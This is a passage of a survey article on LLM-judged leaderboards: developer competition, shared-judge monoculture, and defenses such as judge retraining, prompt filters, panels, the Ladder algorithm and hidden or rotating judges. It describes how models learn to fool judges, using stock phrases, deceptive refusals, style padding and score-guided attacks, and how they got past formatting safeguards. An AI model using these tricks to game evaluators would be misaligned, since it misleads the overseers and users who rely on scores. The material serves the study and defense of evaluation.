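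payoff = weighted average chance of beating a rival − cost of total investment.

The evaluator sets the same weights for everyone. Investment here produces real capability, unlike the effort in Chen, Zhang and Hardt's game, and a developer cares about its win rate instead of its rank.

A stable outcome exists if the returns on extra investment diminish fast enough. If returns are constant and the evaluator nearly always picks the better model, even when the difference is slight, the developers keep overtaking each other, much as in Chen, Zhang and Hardt's game.

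When developers have identical production functions, there is a stable outcome in which they build identical models. Under stronger conditions, nearly identical functions lead to nearly identical models. Comparative advantage can instead lead developers to specialize. The paper's example has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. A developer that invests *x* in its strong area gets a capability of ln(1 + *x*), and the same investment in its weak area yields a quarter of that. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, where a win rate of 100 percent is worth 1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in capability into a chance of winning.

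In the stable outcome, each developer invests one unit in its strong area and nothing in its weak one. It wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its strong area and one-third in its weak area. Investing slightly more in the strong area would raise its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which exactly equals the cost. In the weak area the gain would be only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer has a reason to invest there.

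If both developers were equally strong in both areas, each would invest 1.25 units in each area by the same calculation. Their models would be identical, and each would win half the time. Both models would also be more capable than the specialized models are in their strong areas (0.81 against 0.69), so users are not necessarily worse off when models become alike.

Different methods can also produce similar models. In a second example from Raman and colleagues, two rival developers each put all their money into a different type of investment. The evaluator gives one capability 65 percent of the weight, and the two models end up with almost the same mix of strengths.

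### What the Arena and OpenRouter data show

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight of Arena's categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They also matched the ratings with OpenRouter's traffic from January 2025 to September 2026, covering 71 percent of all tokens.

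Each developer's profile consists of its best model's scores by category, after subtracting the model's overall strength and each category's average. The profile shows where a developer is unusually strong or weak. Google and Meta did relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and relatively badly in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic did relatively well in following instructions and on long queries. In 29 of the 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

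The paper concludes that there is little evidence of a uniform profile, but one of its arguments is weaker than it looks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between two developers' profiles was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 that random shuffling produced. But the researchers subtracted the category averages, which removes anything all developers have in common and makes the remaining differences in each category add up to zero. If the profiles of 21 developers all depart from the average by the same amount, their mean similarity must be −0.05, however large or small that amount is.

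The persistent strengths are better evidence that models still differ. The departures from the average grew larger at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialized, though they are not identical.

Developers tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category with the developer's next top model. Noise in the ratings could explain some of this, because a model with an unluckily low rating seems both further behind and easier to improve on. Raman and colleagues estimated this effect by splitting Arena votes at random and found that it would account for only about 1 point of improvement per 10 points of gap. Their main estimate also corrects for it.

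The pattern depended on how weak a developer was in a category. With that level held fixed, having a stronger rival did not predict more improvement. A developer that worked on its own weak spots and ignored its competitors would produce much the same data, so this result is weaker evidence of competition than it appears from the headline figure.

The top models are now closer together in score. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, over the 20th by 61 percent and over the 50th by 66 percent. Developers that enter many model variants could account for some of this, but the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

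Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. That is consistent with scores attracting users, but the range is wide. A model 150 points behind wins 30 percent of its comparisons with the leader, so this group's large share of traffic doesn't mean that users respond to small differences in rank.

Usage also became less concentrated. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Three developers with 50, 25 and 25 percent of the market count as 2.7 developers, because one is larger than the others. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of developers rose by a factor of 2.7, and the effective number of models by a factor of 2.4. The market was still concentrated during part of that period. Lisk found that five companies accounted for 87 percent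 of the tokens in a sample from August 2025 to February 2026.

Raman and colleagues say that their data do not show that evaluation caused any of this. They add that differences in ratings may not matter to users, and that OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, some of it assigned by automatic routers. Arena's ratings come from human votes, so the findings may not apply to leaderboards with an LLM judge.

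Their finding of lasting strengths seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models hardly specialize, but the two measured different things. Wang and colleagues recorded whether models of very different ability answered correctly, while Arena's voters choose the answer they like. Models could be similar in what they get right and still appeal to different tastes.

### Algorithmic monoculture

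An older worry is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers share one evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that hire in random order, each taking one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, both firms may do best to adopt the algorithm even though the people they hire would be better overall if neither did. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the next name on the list. With separate rankings, the second firm often has a different first choice who is still available, and on average that person is better than the second name on either list. An algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it but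 not enough to make up for this loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies.

The theorem does not apply directly to a shared LLM judge. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of companies can use the same model, so a company that chooses second loses nothing. The risk that everyone makes the same mistake still applies. If several routers learn from one judge, they will all overrate the same model, whereas a customer comparing routers that learned from different judges has some chance of noticing the error.

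A shared evaluator can lead to similar products, but the two are separate issues. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), two competing platforms choose which model to offer. Adding a model that performs well for all users can lead both platforms to switch to it, which leaves users with less common needs worse off.

### Why win rate can reward sameness

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines what producers build when their reward is the chance that a user or router picks their model. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so people usually pick the better answer but make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality.

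In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, an existing model has a value of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer can divide 12 points of value between them. The table adds what users would receive, calculated from the same formula. Weighted win rate, their proposed remedy, multiplies the chance of winning by the value of the answer.

| New model's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Total value to users | Total weighted win rate |
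|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 | 12.0 |

The even split wins more comparisons, but users would be much better off with the specialist, because they can use the old model for the second task. With only 8 points to divide, the developer would do better to specialize even under the ordinary win rate, so the pressure to build all-rounders falls on the stronger developers. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that scoring 12 on one task and 0 on the other is unrealistic, but they show that concentrating on some tasks still has an advantage if each task has a maximum value.

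Noisy choice also means that improving a weaker model can reduce the average value users receive. Suppose the best model has a value of 5 and a weaker one improves from 1 to 4. Users now pick the weaker one 27 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, and the average value they receive falls from 4.93 to 4.73. If the weaker model reaches 4.8, users pick it 45 percent of the time, but the average recovers to 4.91. When models are as closely matched as Arena's, users often pick the worse one but lose little value each time.

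An LLM judge that scores each answer could supply the values that weighted win rate requires, but its errors would then affect both which model wins and how large the reward is. A model that already wins 99.9 percent of comparisons on a task gains almost nothing from an inflated score under ordinary win rate, whereas under the weighted version every extra point increases its reward.

### What a biased shared judge would change

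Suppose the judge in Raman and colleagues' example also likes a certain style, and investing *s* in that style raises a model's apparent strength in both areas by ½ ln(1 + *s*), at the same price of 1/18 per unit. If only one developer invests a unit in the style, its average win rate rises from 50 to about 58 percent. In the stable outcome, both developers invest one unit in style, as much as each invests in its strong area, and their average win rates return to 50 percent. They still specialize in different capabilities, but their models now share a style that users may not want, and each developer has doubled its spending.

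Rival models seem more likely to become alike in style than in capability. Any developer can train against a judge or copy the judge's style through distillation, but skill at coding may depend on data and staff that rivals cannot easily get. In the theory's terms, developers' production functions are more alike for raising the judge's scores than for building a better model.

Liu and colleagues' Qwen models did not match their Llama model's success with GPT-4.1, which limits this argument. If exploits depend this much on the starting model, developers may not converge on the same exploit. The ranking would then favor whichever developer happened to start from a model that learns a good one.

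A shared style would not show up in ratings. If every model gained 50 Elo points by adding headings, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would the category profiles that Raman and colleagues analyzed. So models could keep different strengths, as they found, and still sound more and more alike.

Donahue and Raghavan cite 2025 work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues and by Elliot Kim and colleagues as evidence that models are already too similar. Kim and colleagues' paper is about models making the same errors, not writing in the same way, and shared errors could come from shared training data as easily as from a shared judge. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same prompts to successive models from many developers and track the length, layout and phrasing of the answers. If a judge is responsible, the answers should move toward its known preferences, and the shift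 should be larger among developers that compete for its scores.

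## Making the judge itself harder to exploit

An evaluator can repair a shared judge that rewards the wrong things by retraining it, rewriting its instructions, adjusting its scores or adding more judges. Researchers usually test such repairs on a fixed set of bad answers. This is a weak test, because developers can look for new weaknesses once the old ones stop working. Researchers have trained a model against the repaired judge in only a few studies.

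### Training the judge on bad answers

Zhao and colleagues had found that judges accept stock opening phrases as correct solutions, and they tried to remove this weakness through training. They started with 160,000 answers to questions with known solutions. A larger model had marked each answer right or wrong. For 20,000 of these questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it wrong. These first sentences usually restate the task without solving anything. They then trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

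The smaller judge was tested on ten meaningless answers, none of which were among the added examples. It accepted them 0.1 percent of the time on average and 2.9 percent in the worst case. Its judging of ordinary answers did not get worse. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, the same as GPT-4o's.

However, most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The original 7-billion-parameter model accepted the test answers 12.6 percent of the time, and an earlier judge trained on only the 160,000 answers accepted them 1.1 percent of the time. The extra examples helped more in the worst case, where they cut the acceptance rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

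In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues did not train a model against the repaired judge. Resisting known tricks does not guarantee that a judge will hold up in training, since General-Verifier had resisted most of them and still failed in every training run. Lyu and colleagues report more encouraging results for xVerify, a half-billion-parameter judge built to check answers. It accepted each of their 14 types of worthless answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems. They then trained models against it in six runs of 300 steps, with all 14 types planted beforehand, and saw no exploitation. They counted only those 14 types, so the result does not rule out exploitation by a new one. xVerify also always had a known solution to compare with.

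The exposure measure could also help evaluators repair the judge. In three of four runs where a rule blocked one type of worthless answer, the measure correctly predicted which type the model would exploit instead. An evaluator could use these predictions to fix the next weakness in advance, but would need to sample answers from the developer's model before training.

### Prompt rules and filters

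Changing the judge's instructions takes much less work than retraining it. After early runs produced answers written to win high scores, Liu and colleagues added formatting safeguards and a rule against such answers, but their trained models got past both.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared eight defenses on machine translation. They attacked judges with deliberately poor translations, and without a defense the attacks succeeded 59.7 percent of the time. (StruQ's separate baseline was 66.3 percent.)

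| Defense | What it does | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text section by section | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| LLM detector | Asks a language model to spot attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | Splits words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
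| Delimiters | Mark where the answer starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Added instructions | Warn the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| StruQ, adapted | Separates instructions from the answer with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

For the first three defenses, the last column shows the share of honest answers they let through. For the others, it shows how well they preserved the judge's usual scores.

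The defenses that stopped many attacks also harmed normal judging the most. The LLM detector stopped more than half of the attacks but rejected a third of the honest answers. Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings did little harm but had no measurable benefit.

Li, Xu and colleagues consider the LLM detector the best compromise. Their combined measure averages the remaining attack success with the loss of normal judging, so lower is better, and the detector scores 30.3 percent. But a judge with no defense would score 29.9 percent, because its attack success is 59.7 percent and it loses no normal judging. By this measure, none of the defenses was worth using. An evaluator who worries more about attacks than false alarms might still choose the detector.

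Rewriting the whole judging prompt sometimes helped more. With the prompt from Arena-Hard, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 61.7 percent of the time in pairwise judging. The researchers searched for a better combination of instructions and found a prompt that cut this to 17.5 percent, which has the judge write its own answer before comparing the others. But the new prompt raised the rate from 2.1 to 6.1 percent on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, so an evaluator needs to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

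Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison did not include attackers who knew about a defense and adapted to it. They did adapt their attack to a commercial judge from Alibaba. Known attacks barely changed the judge's scores, but a search guided by those scores, combined with a second method, raised one flawed answer's overall score to about 8 out of 10. This was a single example, but it shows how a judge can pass a standard test and still have a weakness that a persistent developer could find.

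### More reasoning, reference answers and rubrics

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of meaningless answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but the share that the 7-billion-parameter version accepted rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Li, Xu and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

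In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to models trained with judges that reasoned longer. But deceptive answers could inflate those scores, so they aren't evidence that longer reasoning made the judges harder to fool. The reasoning judges also needed as many computers as the model being trained.

A judge can be exploited even when it has a reference answer to check against, as the one in Zhao and colleagues' original accident did. They found that removing the question, so that the judge sees only the reference and the submitted answer, sometimes helps. This cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted meaningless answers from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school math, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions. The method suits tasks where a short reference is enough to decide whether an answer is correct, so it would not help with essays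 or advice.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a reference-based judge with 1.5 billion parameters in training. The judge received the true answer to each math problem, but the model being trained quickly learned to fool it. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early.

Two changes to the training method prevented the worst of this. One penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior, although a similar penalty had failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The other, gradient regularization, steers training away from places where small changes to the model cause large changes in the reward. A weaker judge with gradient regularization could produce the same result as a stronger judge without it. Both changes help developers who want to avoid exploiting their own judge,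 but a leaderboard operator cannot impose them on a developer who only wants a high score.

Rubrics have a similar record. They did not prevent ordinary reward hacking against Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' models learned to satisfy rubrics with longer, less accurate answers.

### Correcting for length and style

When a leaderboard adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, the formula becomes

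log-odds that A beats B = ln(p_A / p_B) + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer).

Here β is the advantage from each extra word. Suppose A and B each win half the time when their answers are equally long, but A wins 60 percent of the time when its answer is 200 words longer. A's odds of winning rise from 1 to 1.5, so the 200 extra words add ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log-odds. The leaderboard leaves out this bonus and ranks the models by strength alone. Headings and lists can have their own terms.

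The correction reduces the reward for padding, but it can also remove credit for length that makes an answer better. It covers only the features the evaluator has listed. AlpacaEval 2.0 already corrected for length when Zheng and colleagues cheated on it with one irrelevant text. One of Liu and colleagues' deceptive models stayed near the top in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2 after the style adjustment, even though it had not trained against the adjusted score.

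Correcting for length doesn't remove family preference either. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, overall similarity of style and several other factors, the estimated family effect did not shrink. Their style measure did not separately track features such as lists and hedging.

### Removing self-preference without human labels

UDA, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, tries to correct self-preference without any human ratings. Each judge compares the same set of models, and each judge's verdicts produce a separate Elo ranking. After a comparison, a model's rating changes by

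K × (result − predicted chance of winning),

where K sets the size of the step and the result is normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA has a small neural network choose K and soften the result. The network sees how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself would have written. If the winner looks much like the judge's own answer, the network might count the verdict as 0.7 of a win and take a smaller step.

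The network learns to move each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges. On 100 prompts with human ratings, the gap between judges' ratings of themselves and other judges' ratings of them ranged from −21 to +56 percent before UDA and from −15 to +4 percent after. This narrowing is expected because the training rewards agreement. The average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence that the ratings became more accurate.

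Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose a model's true rating is 1000 and three judges give it 1000, 1100 and 1100. Moving all three ratings to their average of 1067 makes the two biased judges more accurate but puts the accurate judge 67 points too high, so the total error is still 200 points. The tests also used fixed answers, so they do not show what would happen if developers trained their models to raise the corrected ratings.

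### What a panel can average away

Using several judges protects against the quirks of any one of them, but much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose *k* judges each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, all divided by *k*²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k].

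If judges' errors are independent, averaging the scores of five judges reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68 of a single judge's, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 18 percent. Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share, so no number of judges with this correlation can cut the typical error by more than about 23 percent.

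The same formula gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here five judges are worth about 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the formula to developers who search for high scores. They prove an upper bound on how much the winner's score should overstate its quality on average. The bound grows with the spread of the panel's error and, slowly, with the number of candidates. If errors are normally distributed, the luckiest of 100 independent candidates gains an average of 2.51 standard deviations of a single judge's error. To gain as much against the panel of five, a developer would need about 500 candidates with five verdicts on each, or 2,500 verdicts instead of 100. Getting that many verdicts is a real obstacle with human judges, but only a small one when the judges are models.

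Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel, like a single judge, needs outside evidence about quality, because its scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Disagreement between judges, which many evaluators treat as a warning sign, would not expose an error such as every judge adding half a point for headings.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Three studies measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check labels for online shopping data.

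| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five open models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt, *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier judges were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were often wrong on the same cases. Choosing judges from different companies did not reduce this overlap. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 for Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, using different model families helped somewhat. The correlation was 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them.

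A mixed panel like the one for AA-Briefcase can still reduce family preference, even if its judges share other errors.

The errors of frontier and open models were only weakly correlated (0.07). When Hossain and colleagues added five open judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding independent judges helps little if they are often wrong. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were not much more accurate than the open ones, and the mixed panel did best.

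Kohli compared panels of judges with their best members. On one dataset, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the items had human labels, and the best judge varied across datasets. A panel can still protect an evaluator who doesn't know which judge to trust, and in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge.

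Shared errors can also make a leaderboard's rankings look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

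### How to combine the verdicts

Many panels average their judges' scores, so one badly wrong judge can move the result. Suppose three judges each give an answer 6 points, and a developer finds a trick that raises one judge's score to 9. The average rises to 7, but the median stays at 6 unless the developer also raises a second judge's score.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends this idea to judges that score several qualities at once by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Real judges sometimes fail badly. On some multilingual prompts, the smallest of the paper's 13 judges returned unreadable output for 33 percent of answers, and the software would record those scores as zeros.

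The researchers then corrupted up to half of the scores. The geometric median was about 19 percent more accurate than the average on one kind of corruption and far more accurate when the false scores were extreme. The largest gains are less impressive because some of the extreme scores lay outside the allowed scale, and a simple range check would catch those. When judges were merely imprecise, the average worked better.

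The median can't help when most judges make the same mistake. More elaborate voting rules don't solve this either. Kohli gave more weight to accurate judges, which closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Hossain and colleagues built a system to choose the best voting rule for each dataset, and it chose a plain majority on each of eight outside datasets.

### Choosing judges and deciding when to stop

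Since many judges add little, an evaluator can save money by calling fewer. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labeled examples to decide which judges to call. They start with an empty panel and repeatedly add the judge that most reduces the squared error on validation examples, until no remaining judge reduces it by more than 0.005. Some judges help only on certain kinds of examples, such as adversarial ones, and the system calls them only for those.

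| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Chosen panel | Average cost, in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Checking mathematical reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

A larger panel was not always more accurate. On Chatbot Arena preferences, the method stopped after one judge, and calling all seven would have been slightly worse. On hard mathematics, the full panel of five did best. When Zhu and colleagues used learned weights for the judges' verdicts instead of counting them equally, the full panel usually had the lowest error, but it cost more.

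The method assumes that future answers will resemble the labeled examples. On a contested leaderboard, developers have a reason to change their answers, and a judge that looks redundant now might be the only one that resists a later trick. Zhu and colleagues did not test their panels against developers who adapt.

### Training against a panel

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a panel of evaluators remains reliable when a model is trained against it. The model solved grade-school math problems, and its reward was the average of four evaluators' confidence that each solution was correct. This reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

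This was not an ideal test of a panel, because the evaluators were small and one of them was the model in training. The researchers also averaged the evaluators' confidence, so the model could gain by persuading only some of them. Stronger judges and a median vote would probably be harder to exploit, but neither Hossain and colleagues nor Acharya and colleagues trained a model against the panels they studied.

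## Keeping scores trustworthy over repeated rounds

Repairing a judge once is unlikely to be enough, because developers keep submitting models and learning from the scores. An evaluator can slow this learning by limiting what each round reveals, and can check periodically whether the scores still track quality. Each of these measures reduces transparency, makes results harder to compare with earlier ones, or costs money.

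### How repeated scoring leaks a test

Scores alone can reveal much of a secret test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests like Kaggle's, where teams submit a list of predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows how many are correct. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and a team doesn't know which. The team submits many lists of random guesses and keeps the lists that score above 50 percent. It then takes a majority vote of those lists on each label and submits the result.

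If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, a random list that beats 50 percent does so by only 0.6 points on average. After 1,000 submissions, the team has about 500 such lists, and their small advantages add up to a majority vote that should score about 61 percent. That vote would still score 50 percent on labels the leaderboard doesn't use. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n).

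Few developers would submit random guesses, but keeping the best of many variants has a milder version of the same effect.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the team's previous best:

1. A team submits an entry, and the operator scores it privately on the test set.
2. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than a set margin, the operator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
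3. Otherwise, the operator shows the team its old score again.

The table shows how this works with a margin of 1 point.

| Submission | Private score | Score the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 72 |

The team can't tell whether its second entry did better than its third, so it can't sort lucky guesses from unlucky ones. It also receives few new scores, because a score between 0 and 100 can rise by a point only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that, after *k* submissions scored on *n* labels, the error in the published score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by about a quarter, while the inflation from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold.

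A second version of the Ladder needs no preset margin, because it requires an entry to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed. Teams had overfitted little in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to correct. The evidence that it helps comes from their proof and from a simulated attack, in which it allowed only a small bias.

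With this protection, developers can't see real improvements smaller than the margin. The simplest version also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the rule to each place in the ranking instead of each team, so extra accounts don't help.

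The Ladder protects a fixed test set against overfitting, but it does not correct a judge's systematic errors. It guarantees only that a published score is close to what the same scoring method would give on fresh examples. If a judge overrates deceptive refusals, it will overrate them on fresh prompts too. A trick that adds 10 points exceeds the margin required for a new score, so the operator publishes the inflated score. The Ladder also does not limit how often a developer can run a public test in private.

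### Hidden prompts

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps its test prompts secret. According to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026), people wrote 24,000 prompts on 12 types of hazard for the first version, and some are held in reserve to replace prompts that stop being useful. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, an independent framework, while the median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade over time.

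Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts are fair. MLCommons partly addresses this by publishing a separate set of practice prompts. It also needs an agreement with each provider before it can run the test, because thousands of requests for harmful material would normally trigger the provider's abuse detection.

Secret prompts for testing a closed model normally pass through its developer's servers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind is testing with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others. A Gemini Flash Lite model runs on the test prompts in a sealed computing environment, so Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The environment runs on Google's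 cloud, so outsiders have to rely on its cryptographic proofs that nobody has opened it.

Blum and Hardt's attack shows that even a perfectly secret test leaks information through its scores, and *CapBencher* makes the same criticism of private benchmarks. An operator therefore has reason to both hide prompts and limit feedback. Truong and colleagues' work on adaptive coverage showed that the operator also has to keep adding new kinds of task.

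### Hidden and rotating judges

An operator can also hide the judge. When AILuminate launched, the developers of the tested models had no access to the model that scored the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). This prevents developers from optimizing directly against the judge, but it also makes a score hard to challenge, because they can't rerun the judge to check for mistakes.

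A hidden judge may still resemble public ones. MLCommons built AILuminate's evaluator by combining and fine-tuning open safety models, so a developer could train against similar models. Liu and colleagues' Llama model scored well with GPT-4.1 as the judge after training against a small model that imitated a different OpenAI model, which suggests this approach could work. No one has reported testing the approach on AILuminate.

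With rotation, developers can use several judges without paying for all of them to score every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to answers in turn, so that each judge scores an equal share of every model's answers. A judge that scores one model unusually high then affects only its share of that model's scores, and the stricter judges offset it.

Five models served as both the judges and the models being judged in a test of the method. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it judged itself but came last when the full panel judged it. The table shows how often each method's top model differed from the full panel's, with five judge calls per conversation.

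| Method | Different winner from the full panel |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues measure success by agreement with the full panel, so their method keeps any bias that all five judges share. Rotation also doesn't stop developers from learning to exploit the judges, because a trick that works on one judge still raises the average score, and a developer can practice against all five.

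Replacing the judges between rounds would make tricks learned against the old ones less useful, but it would also make scores harder to compare across rounds. An operator could have the old and new judges score the same set of answers to see how much of a change in scores comes from the judge. This roughly doubles the cost of judging those answers.

### A held-out second judge

An operator can also reserve a second judge for checking the first. The first judge's scores determine the public ranking, while the second judge scores a sample of the same answers. As in the training experiments, a widening gap between their scores is a warning sign.

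Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used GPT-5 in this way to check GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about one-sixteenth as much. They compared five versions of Llama, one of which was instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano badly overrated that version, and the check against GPT-5 revealed the error.

A second judge that costs 16 times as much per answer adds 80 percent to the judging bill if it scores 5 percent of the answers. The check misses errors that both judges make, as happened with gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

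The operator also has to keep the second judge's scores private, because developers could start optimizing against that judge too if they saw them. Removing a model after it fails a check reveals a little about the judge, but much less than publishing a score for every submission would.

### Retiring worn-out tests

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in 2024. The benchmark has no LLM judge, but it became unreliable in ways that would affect a judged one too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

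That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all of them but solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, and the record was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is easier to explain if it had seen related material in training.

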